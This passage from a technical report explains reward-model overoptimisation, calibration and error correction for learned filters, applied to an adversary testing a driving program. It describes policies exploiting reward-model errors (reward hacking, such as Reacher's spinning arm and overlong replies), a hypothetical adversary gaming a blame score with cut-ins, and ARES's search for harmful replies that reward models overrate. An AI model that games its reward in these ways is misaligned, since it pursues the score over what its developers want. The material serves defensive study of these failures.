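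Tien and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their HalfCheetah episodes ranged from random to expert behaviour and the learned score was roughly right. But McKinney and colleagues did not find the same effect in a small grid world, and they caution that failures in more complex tasks may have other causes.

A blame score may mislead a tester who reuses it on the next version of a driving program. The new adversary begins with clumsy collisions, but the latest comparisons used to train the score may all show the old adversary's skilled attacks. Before relying on the score, the tester could train a fresh adversary on it and have people judge some of the resulting crashes.

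### Optimising past the peak

Neither experiment shows how the damage grows as optimisation continues. Measuring that with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies and always labelled the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a chatbot against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

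They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the chatbot's replies have the same probabilities as before and grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

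The constants α and β differ between the two methods. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the gain peak sooner. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

The table works through the first formula with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Candidates | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
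| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The small model's own score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop at 150. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then passed a fair test of its predictions for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, α stayed almost constant as the reward model grew while β fell, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times did not.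 Chatbot size mattered less, since chatbots with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall after the peak mainly to replies unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long. The spinning arm in Reacher is the same kind of error. Random scoring errors do not explain the fall. When they are normally distributed, as in the earlier example with 16 replies, they reduce the gain but do not reverse it.

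Test results were somewhat more informative here than in the robot tasks. Reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons tended to do equally well under optimisation, though Gao and colleagues call the evidence weak. Their experiment also does not measure any difference between the gold model and what people want.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's replies. Correcting for reply length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. SAGE used one of these methods, direct preference optimisation, to generate traffic.

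Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for how gold score depends on the amount of comparison data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its comparisons had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt.

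This peak grew extremely slowly, roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons. The square-root formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation for the smallest reward model, but log M alone explained 99.0 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. With larger reward models and noise-free labels, the square-root formula fit significantly better than log M alone.

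Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain in a simplified model of the problem:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true quality among replies, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of possible replies relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, more optimisation raises the limit, but once K exceeds the second term, only more comparisons can raise it.

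The first part agrees with the early rise that Gao and colleagues found, but the theory does not predict the fall after the peak. The proof that developers can get close to the limit uses a reward model that gives every reply its expected quality given the data. With such a model, extra optimisation stops helping but does no harm. The fall therefore depends on errors that real networks make and this ideal model does not. The experiments used neither human labels nor actual policy training, so they confirm only part of the 2022 results.

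### ARES: when the chatbot and the reward model fail together

A developer can also search for a reward model's errors. *ARES* (April 2026), a paper by researchers at Amazon and Stony Brook University, describes a way to look for requests where a chatbot gives a harmful reply and the reward model scores it highly. Training on such scores would encourage the harmful behaviour.

Liang, Ma and colleagues used a language model to write harmful requests in plausible professional or educational settings, along with a harmful reply and a safe one for each request. A judge model rated the chatbot's own reply from 0 to 5 for harm. The results fall into three groups: the chatbot fails but the reward model gives its reply a low score, the chatbot replies safely but the reward model overrates the prepared harmful reply, or both models fail. The search then made more use of the settings that had worked.

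Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model first, because its score would guide the chatbot's training. They trained it on the comparisons it had got wrong, mixed with ordinary comparisons and examples of harmless requests that a chatbot should answer. They then trained the chatbot using the repaired model's score.

The system was small, with a 1.7-billion-parameter chatbot and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The table compares its result with that of the same two-stage training on about 10,800 general safety comparisons.

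| Test | Before safety training (%) | General safety data (%) | ARES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject, safe replies | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| HarmBench, safe replies | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safe replies | 74 | 82 | 96 |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The original reward model had an overall accuracy of 94.8 percent on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, but only 78.7 percent on one group of difficult safety questions. The repair raised the second score to 94.8 percent.

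Repairing the reward model seems to have helped the chatbot too. When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on 3,000 discovered requests but kept the original reward model, it gave safe replies to 86 percent of HarmBench requests. The full method, which repairs the reward model first, reached 91 percent with 2,000 examples. They did not test repairing the chatbot first, so the evidence that the reward model must come first is indirect.

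The search exposed weaknesses in 63.5 percent of attempts before the repair and 4.3 percent afterwards. The paper does not report how many of these were joint failures. The second search used the same catalogue of topics and settings as the first, so it was unlikely to find harms outside that catalogue.

The judge chose many of the examples that corrected the reward model, and an LLM judge also measured the final safety rates. The judge may therefore have biased the repair, although Liang and colleagues argue that it cannot because the chatbot trains on the reward model's score. Three people checked the judge on 100 replies from the search and agreed with 96 percent of its "unsafe" labels and all of its "safe" ones. Those replies came from before the repair, so the check did not cover replies from a chatbot trained on the repaired score.

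### An adversary trained on a learned filter

An adversary trained to maximise a learned blame score may find crashes that only look like the tested car's fault. This is an inference from the robot and chatbot results, since none of these studies measured it in crash tests.

Suppose the tested car often followed too closely in the crashes it caused, and the reward model learned to treat a small gap ahead as a sign of fault. An adversary could cut in just in front of the tested car and brake at once. The crash would get a high score because the gap was tiny, even though the tested car had no time to react. If such cut-ins were rare in the training data, held-out accuracy would barely reflect the mistake.

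An adversary that can earn a high reward this way would produce a few crashes that engineers have to discard, and its training would also give it little incentive to find real faults. The tester might remove all the false accepts by hand, find nothing left and conclude that the car drives safely, when the adversary had stopped searching for the car's mistakes.

A tester can check for over-optimisation by saving the adversary at several points in its training and having people judge, say, 100 crashes from each. If the learned score keeps rising while the share of crashes that people blame on the tested car falls, optimisation has gone too far. With 100 crashes, each share would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large decline.

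A tester could also adapt the search in ARES to look for false rejects. The tester would reward the adversary for finding crashes that the learned filter scores low but where a separate check, such as a reference driver, indicates that the tested car was at fault. People would then confirm the results before using them as training data, because the adversary would be optimising against the separate check too.

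### How well the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to label new episodes as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final gold score by β d log k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they did not test these assumptions.

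Tien and colleagues tested fresh labels by adding comparisons involving ten new episodes in each of 50 rounds and continuing to train both the reward model and the policy. Held-out accuracy stayed high, but the policies still performed poorly. ARES had better results with examples chosen because a model had failed on them. The HalfCheetah results also suggest keeping comparisons of early, clumsy behaviour if anyone will later train a new policy on the reward model's score.

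An ensemble can reduce errors that differ between reward models. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. Training data from the other room were scarce, and single networks sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. New policies trained on a single network's scores often did much worse than the original policy. When the researchers averaged the scores of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

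Averaging the outputs of five networks cuts the typical size of their error by more than half if their errors are independent. It doesn't reduce an error that all five share, and networks trained on the same Reacher episodes might all learn to reward speed. For language models, Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles helped. In the title of one, Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

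Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues added a penalty for KL divergence and found that it worked like stopping training early and did not give a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Tien and colleagues tried four penalty strengths in a robot task, using a second network to estimate the divergence. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy could exploit that network's errors as well.

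A limit on KL divergence still helps if the developer sets it near the peak. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the limit grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, a developer with ten times as many comparisons can use about ten times as many candidates, but must first find a suitable starting number by experiment. In a crash test, however, a strict limit may prevent the adversary from producing the unusual traffic that would expose a real fault.

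Changing the reward model's inputs sometimes worked better than any of these. In Reacher, removing inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the policy. This did not help in Feeding, because the network needed the misleading input, which was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In Itch Scratching, neither more data nor a larger network solved the task, but performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input for whether the robot had scratched the spot. For a blame score, a comparable input would be whether a reference driver could have avoided the crash by braking. The network would then not have to work this out from positions and speeds, though the reference driver's mistakes would carry over into the score.

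## How well calibrated reward models are, and what an error does to a safety result

When a tester uses a finished reward model only to sort recorded crashes, no adversary is trying to raise the score. The tester still needs to know how far to trust the model's probabilities and how often it sorts a crash incorrectly.

### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of how far probabilities are off is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a developer collects comparisons that played no part in training and sorts them into bins by predicted probability. In each bin, the developer compares the average prediction with the share of predictions that came true. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

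$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{predicted}_m - \text{observed}_m\big|$$

Here n is the total number of pairs and n_m is the number in bin m. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 pairs of crashes. Each prediction is the probability that judges prefer the crash the model scored higher, so the bins start at 50 percent.

| Bin (%) | Pairs | Average prediction (%) | Came true (%) | Gap | Gap × share of pairs |
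|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 | 100 | 55 | 53 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 60–70 | 100 | 65 | 61 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 70–80 | 200 | 75 | 69 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 80–90 | 200 | 85 | 76 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 90–100 | 400 | 97 | 87 | 10 | 4.0 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 7.6 percentage points. This model is overconfident in every bin, but the ECE alone doesn't show that because it is calculated from the size of each gap, not its direction.

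*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich study of reward models, enters every pair both as A against B and as B against A, which gives the same result. If a developer entered each pair only once, with the preferred item first, the figure would be meaningless because the first item would win 100 percent of the time in every bin.

A model can have a low ECE and still have serious faults. If the model in the table gave every pair a probability of 75.2 percent, which is its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but its probabilities would not distinguish easy pairs from doubtful ones. Errors can also cancel out within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 30 percent, when it rains 20 percent of the time in one set of conditions and 40 percent in another. A blame score could similarly be overconfident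 at roundabouts and underconfident on motorways.

Chance, by contrast, raises the measured ECE. On 1,000 pairs, even a perfectly calibrated model that made the predictions in the table would typically have a measured ECE of about 2 points, because the observed shares vary at random.

### Why labels without disagreement push scores apart

The labels can make a reward model overconfident. The table gives the average Bradley-Terry loss for one pair of crashes at different score gaps, first when every judge prefers crash A and then when four in five do.

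| Score gap | Predicted probability of A | Loss if all judges prefer A | Loss if four in five prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.818 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.600 |

When one judge in five dissents, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, where the predicted probability is 80 percent. A wider gap raises the loss on the dissenting answers by more than it lowers the loss on the others. If all the judges agree, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 until training stops, as with the pairs that AED built by rule.

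Human labels can also make a reward model overconfident if each pair is labelled only once. A fifth of judges might have chosen the other response, but the dataset contains only one answer, which a large network can memorise. On new pairs, judges may then agree with the model only 80 percent of the time when it is 99 percent confident.

Whether a prediction of 99.97 percent is too high depends on whose labels it predicts. If a network has learned AED's criteria perfectly, a figure that close to 100 percent is justified for how those criteria would label a pair. It is far too high for engineers who would split four to one, because only 80 percent of them would agree with the predicted label. An expected calibration error (ECE) therefore means little unless the developer says whose labels were used to calculate it.

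Softened labels limit how far apart training pushes the two scores. With labels of 0.95 and 0.05 in place of 1 and 0, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94. But that limit is the same for an obvious choice and a close call, so the model can't learn from it which pairs people disagree about. It can learn that only from repeated judgments of the same or similar pairs.

### Measurements from 2026

*RewardUQ* compares four methods that give each chatbot reply a score and an estimate of how uncertain that score is. The first trains 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model. The second trains eight sets of adjustments to the language model itself. The third runs a single model 20 times with different parts randomly switched off, and the fourth calculates the uncertainty of one final layer from the training pairs. The researchers trained the models on three datasets, each with between about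 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench.

The ECE mostly stayed below 10 points, partly because the researchers had looked for settings that kept it to 5 points or less on separate validation data. Smaller models gave many probabilities near 50 percent and were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from it. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when other developers had already trained that model to score replies.

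The spread of scores within an ensemble can overstate its uncertainty. Comparisons do not fix where zero lies, so two networks can make identical predictions for every pair while one scores every response five points higher. To prevent such offsets, the researchers added a training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps each network's scores centred near zero.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measures whether a single reply is good, normal or bad, which is closer to what a filter needs. Its reward model gives a probability to each whole-number score from 1 to 9. The chance that reply A beats reply B is then the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. The paper proves that training on comparisons alone keeps pushing the winner's score towards 9 and the loser's towards 1, so bounding the scale does not remove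 the pressure towards extremes.

In a second version, the researchers added quality labels, which tie good replies to scores of 7 to 9, normal ones to 4 to 6 and bad ones to 1 to 3. On RewardBench, the version trained only on comparisons had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.62 percent, compared with 5.18 percent for the version with quality labels.

The paper reports that 5.18 percent is an 80.6 percent reduction from a baseline of 26.72 percent. But the baseline appears to be the language model before any reward training, so the comparison does not show that this kind of score is better calibrated than an ordinary Bradley-Terry score. The fall from 10.62 to 5.18 percent is better evidence, and it suggests that labels on individual items improve calibration as well as set a threshold.

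In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 satisfaction ratings instead of pairwise comparisons. A language model inferred the ratings from users' follow-up messages to a chatbot's replies. To turn score differences into probabilities, they fitted a rescaling formula to half of the RM-Bench Normal test set. On the other half, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.76 percent. An older reward model, ArmoRM, had an ECE of 8.81 percent, but they do not say whether its scores were rescaled in the same way.

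A small share of wrong labels had a large effect on this model's safety judgments. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 ratings, about 0.3 percent of the data, that had counted such refusals as bad replies. The correction raised the accuracy of the smaller version of the model from 28.5 to 90.4 percent on test pairs where refusing was right, but lowered it from 97.0 to 72.0 percent where a normal answer was right.

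Thies and colleagues ranked the reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer test in which a model picks the best of four replies. They converted the scores to probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula for several options and calculated an ECE for each model. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, though the two rankings did not match exactly. The rankings matched most closely for safety and for spotting off-topic replies, and least closely for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest this is because replies on safety can be more or less correct, whereas a small error makes a mathematical answer wrong.

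Only one of the five studies uses simulated control tasks, which have more in common with driving. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained reward models that score each step of a segment and add up the scores. Their method updates an estimate of the network's uncertainty after every comparison. Tracking this for every weight would take too much memory, so they track only a few directions in which the weights can vary. They then sample possible networks and ask about the pair they expect to be most informative. In the abstract they claim better calibration than other Bayesian methods, but in the introduction they claim only that it is "on par with or better than" that of the four methods they tested.

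### Why the figures cannot be ranked

It would be tempting to conclude that 2.76 percent beats 5.18 percent, but the two figures describe different predictions.

| Models measured | What they predict | Test data | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four uncertainty methods | The better of two replies | RewardBench | Mostly below 10% |
| Model with scores from 1 to 9 and quality labels | Whether a reply is good, normal or bad | RewardBench | 5.18% |
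| Model trained on users' reactions | The better of two replies | Half of RM-Bench Normal | 2.76% after rescaling |
| Models on RewardBench 2 | The best of four replies | RewardBench 2 | Differs by model |
| Models for control tasks | The better of two segments | D4RL and V-D4RL | Compared with four other methods |

Good calibration on one of these tasks does not guarantee good calibration on another. Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated for pairs and still be wrong about the probability that an item comes first among several, and vice versa. The test sets also differ in difficulty and in who labeled them.

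Rescaling also complicates the comparison, because Peng and colleagues fitted their formula to examples from the same test set, and a similar fit would probably have lowered the other models' ECE too. None of the studies covered blame for a crash, so a tester would have to measure the calibration of a blame score separately.

### Correcting the number of faults

Suppose a simulator records 1,000 crashes, and the tested car caused 300 of them. A filter keeps 90 percent of those 300 and rejects 80 percent of the other 700.

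| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested car at fault | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Tested car not at fault | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

A tester who counts every accepted crash as a fault reports 41 percent when the true share is 30 percent. The tester can correct this if both error rates are known. Let k be the share of real faults the filter keeps, r the share of other crashes it rejects, and f the true share of faults. The share it accepts, q, is then

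$$q = k f + (1-r)(1-f)$$

Solving for f gives

$$f = \frac{q + r - 1}{k + r - 1} = \frac{0.41 + 0.80 - 1}{0.90 + 0.80 - 1} = 0.30$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction when a survey relies on an imperfect medical test. The correction recovers the number of crashes the car caused but does not identify which ones. The 410 accepted crashes still include 140 that the car did not cause, and 30 that it did cause are still among the rejected ones.

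To estimate k and r, people have to label a sample of crashes. If they label 200, about 60 will be real faults and 140 will not, so neither estimate is very precise. In a much larger batch with the same shares, the corrected figure would have a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points.

If those 200 crashes are a random draw from the same batch, the tester can use them better without the formula. The share of faults among the 200 estimates f directly, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. Calculating the share separately for accepted and rejected crashes, then weighting the two shares by 41 and 59 percent, lowers the standard error to about 2.5 points. The formula is most useful when the labels come from an earlier batch, but then it works only if k and r have stayed the same.

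The correction also works poorly when faults are rare. If the tested car caused only 1 percent of the crashes, an error of three points in r would shift the corrected share by about four points, several times the true share. For a car that seldom makes mistakes, having people check every accepted crash and a sample of the rejected ones works better.

### What happens when the adversary changes

Suppose the developer trains a new adversary, which produces more crashes that only look like the tested car's fault. The car still causes 300 of 1,000 crashes, but the filter now rejects only 60 percent of the other 700, so it accepts 270 + 280 = 550 crashes. The table also includes another adversary that finds faults the filter tends to miss.

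| Adversary | Real faults kept (%) | Other crashes rejected (%) | Accepted | Share of faults after the old correction (%) | True share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 80 | 410 | 30 | 30 |
| More crashes that look like faults | 90 | 60 | 550 | 50 | 30 |
| More faults that the filter misses | 60 | 80 | 320 | 17 | 30 |

In the second row, the developer would conclude that the car had become much more dangerous, but engineers would probably discover the mistake when they watched the crashes. The third row is worse for a safety claim, because the car appears to have improved and 120 of its 300 faults are among the rejected crashes.

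We cannot tell what went wrong from the number of accepted crashes alone. The filter would also have accepted 550 if its error rates had stayed the same and the tested car had really caused 500 of the 1,000 crashes. To tell the two cases apart, we need to label crashes from the new batch.

### Rescaling the scores

Rescaling corrects the probabilities without changing the order. The method Peng and colleagues used, called Platt scaling, converts a score s into

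$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

A developer chooses a and b so that the probabilities fit one set of labels as well as possible, then calculates the ECE on other labels. If s is the difference between two scores, b should be zero, because swapping the two items has to turn a probability of 80 percent into 20 percent. That leaves only a to fit, which stretches or shrinks the score differences.

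In the invented table at the beginning, multiplying every score gap by 0.6 lowers a 97 percent prediction to 89 percent and an 85 percent prediction to 74 percent. If we treat each pair as having its bin's average prediction, the ECE falls from 7.6 to about 2.0 points. Accuracy stays at 75.2 percent because the model still gives the same crash the higher score in every pair.

For a filter, s is the score of a single crash, and the labels record whether the tested car was at fault. In this case b matters because it sets the threshold, which comparisons do not determine.

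With enough labels, rescaling makes the average probability match the observed share of faults in crashes like the labelled ones. The probabilities may still be wrong at some scores, because the two-parameter formula may have the wrong shape. Rescaling also cannot move a real fault above an ambush that the model scored higher.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled crashes

A tester who needs only a yes or no for each crash can skip the probabilities and set the threshold directly. People label a random sample of crashes, and the tester sorts the real faults in it by score. If the sample contains 60 real faults and the filter should keep 90 percent of them, the tester sets the threshold so that 54 pass.

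The filter may keep more or less than 90 percent of other faults. With 60 labelled faults, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. Even if the tester sets the threshold beforehand and the filter keeps all 60 faults, it could still miss up to about 5 percent of faults. To measure the error rate fairly, the tester also needs labels that were not used to choose the threshold.

Conformal methods choose the threshold so that the expected error rate has a proven limit. To limit false rejects to 10 percent, the tester adds one to the number of labelled faults, multiplies by 0.10, and rounds down. With 60 faults this gives 6.1, which rounds down to 6, so the threshold is the sixth-lowest score among the faults. The filter accepts any crash that scores at least that high.

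Suppose the tested car causes another crash of the same general kind. If the new fault and the 60 old ones all come from the same source, the new fault's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 61. The filter rejects the new fault only if its score is among the lowest six, which has a probability of 6/61, or 9.8 percent.

The proof doesn't require a good reward model, but with a poor one the threshold will be so low that most ambushes get through as well. A stricter limit requires more labelled faults, and a limit of 1 percent requires at least 99.

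The guarantee holds only on average over possible samples and possible new crashes, so an unlucky set of 60 can produce a threshold that misses more than 10 percent of faults. The missed faults may also all come from one type of road. The tester can set a separate threshold for each type of road, but then needs enough labelled faults from each.

The main weakness is the assumption that new faults resemble the old ones. More precisely, if the old and new faults were mixed, there must be no statistical way to tell which came first. A new adversary can break this assumption, and so can a new version of the tested car that makes different mistakes. An adversary that trains on the score is especially likely to break it. In the third row of the table above, a threshold that had met the 10 percent limit would miss 40 percent of the faults.

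### Sending uncertain crashes to people

The tester can set two thresholds on the filter's score, accept crashes above the upper one, reject those below the lower one, and have people judge the rest.

Peng and colleagues measured how accuracy changes if they use their model only for pairs with a large score difference. About half of the pairs qualified, and the model was right on 87 percent of them, compared with 77 to 78 percent of the whole test set, depending on model size. If people judged the other half without mistakes, overall accuracy would rise to about 93 percent, and the remaining errors would all be on pairs that the model scored far apart.

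*RewardUQ* counts such confident errors separately. It gives each reply a range of plausible scores and treats a prediction as confident only if the two replies' ranges do not overlap. A crash filter could use the same idea by sending people every crash whose score range includes the threshold. The number of crashes people review would then depend partly on how wide the developer makes the ranges.

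Human review improves results only for the cases that reviewers see, and only when they judge those cases correctly, so it doesn't fix the model's confident errors about crashes.

### Checking rejected crashes

To find those errors, people also have to label some of the crashes that the filter confidently rejects. Suppose they check a random 100 of the 590 rejected crashes and find five real faults. They would estimate that the filter discarded about 30 real faults in all, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 10 to 67. If they find none, the filter could still have discarded up to about 17.

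This check also works after a change of adversary, provided that people label new crashes. With the adversary that produced more apparent faults, about 49 percent of the 550 accepted crashes are real faults, as are 6.7 percent of the 450 rejected ones. Samples from the two groups therefore lead to an estimate of

$$0.49 \times 550 + 0.067 \times 450 \approx 300$$

The tester does not have to assume anything about the filter's error rates. With 100 labels from each group, the standard error is a little under 30 crashes.

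This calculation requires random samples. Crashes just below the threshold probably contain more real faults, so checking those first is a good way to find individual mistakes, but checking only those reveals nothing about faults with very low scores. A tester can sample crashes near the threshold more heavily as long as every rejected crash has some chance of selection, and then weight the results to correct for the unequal chances.

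If the tester has already used the learned score to train the adversary, there may be few rejected crashes to check, because the adversary has learned to avoid them. The tester can then train another adversary without the score, run the filter on its crashes and have people label a sample of the rejected ones.
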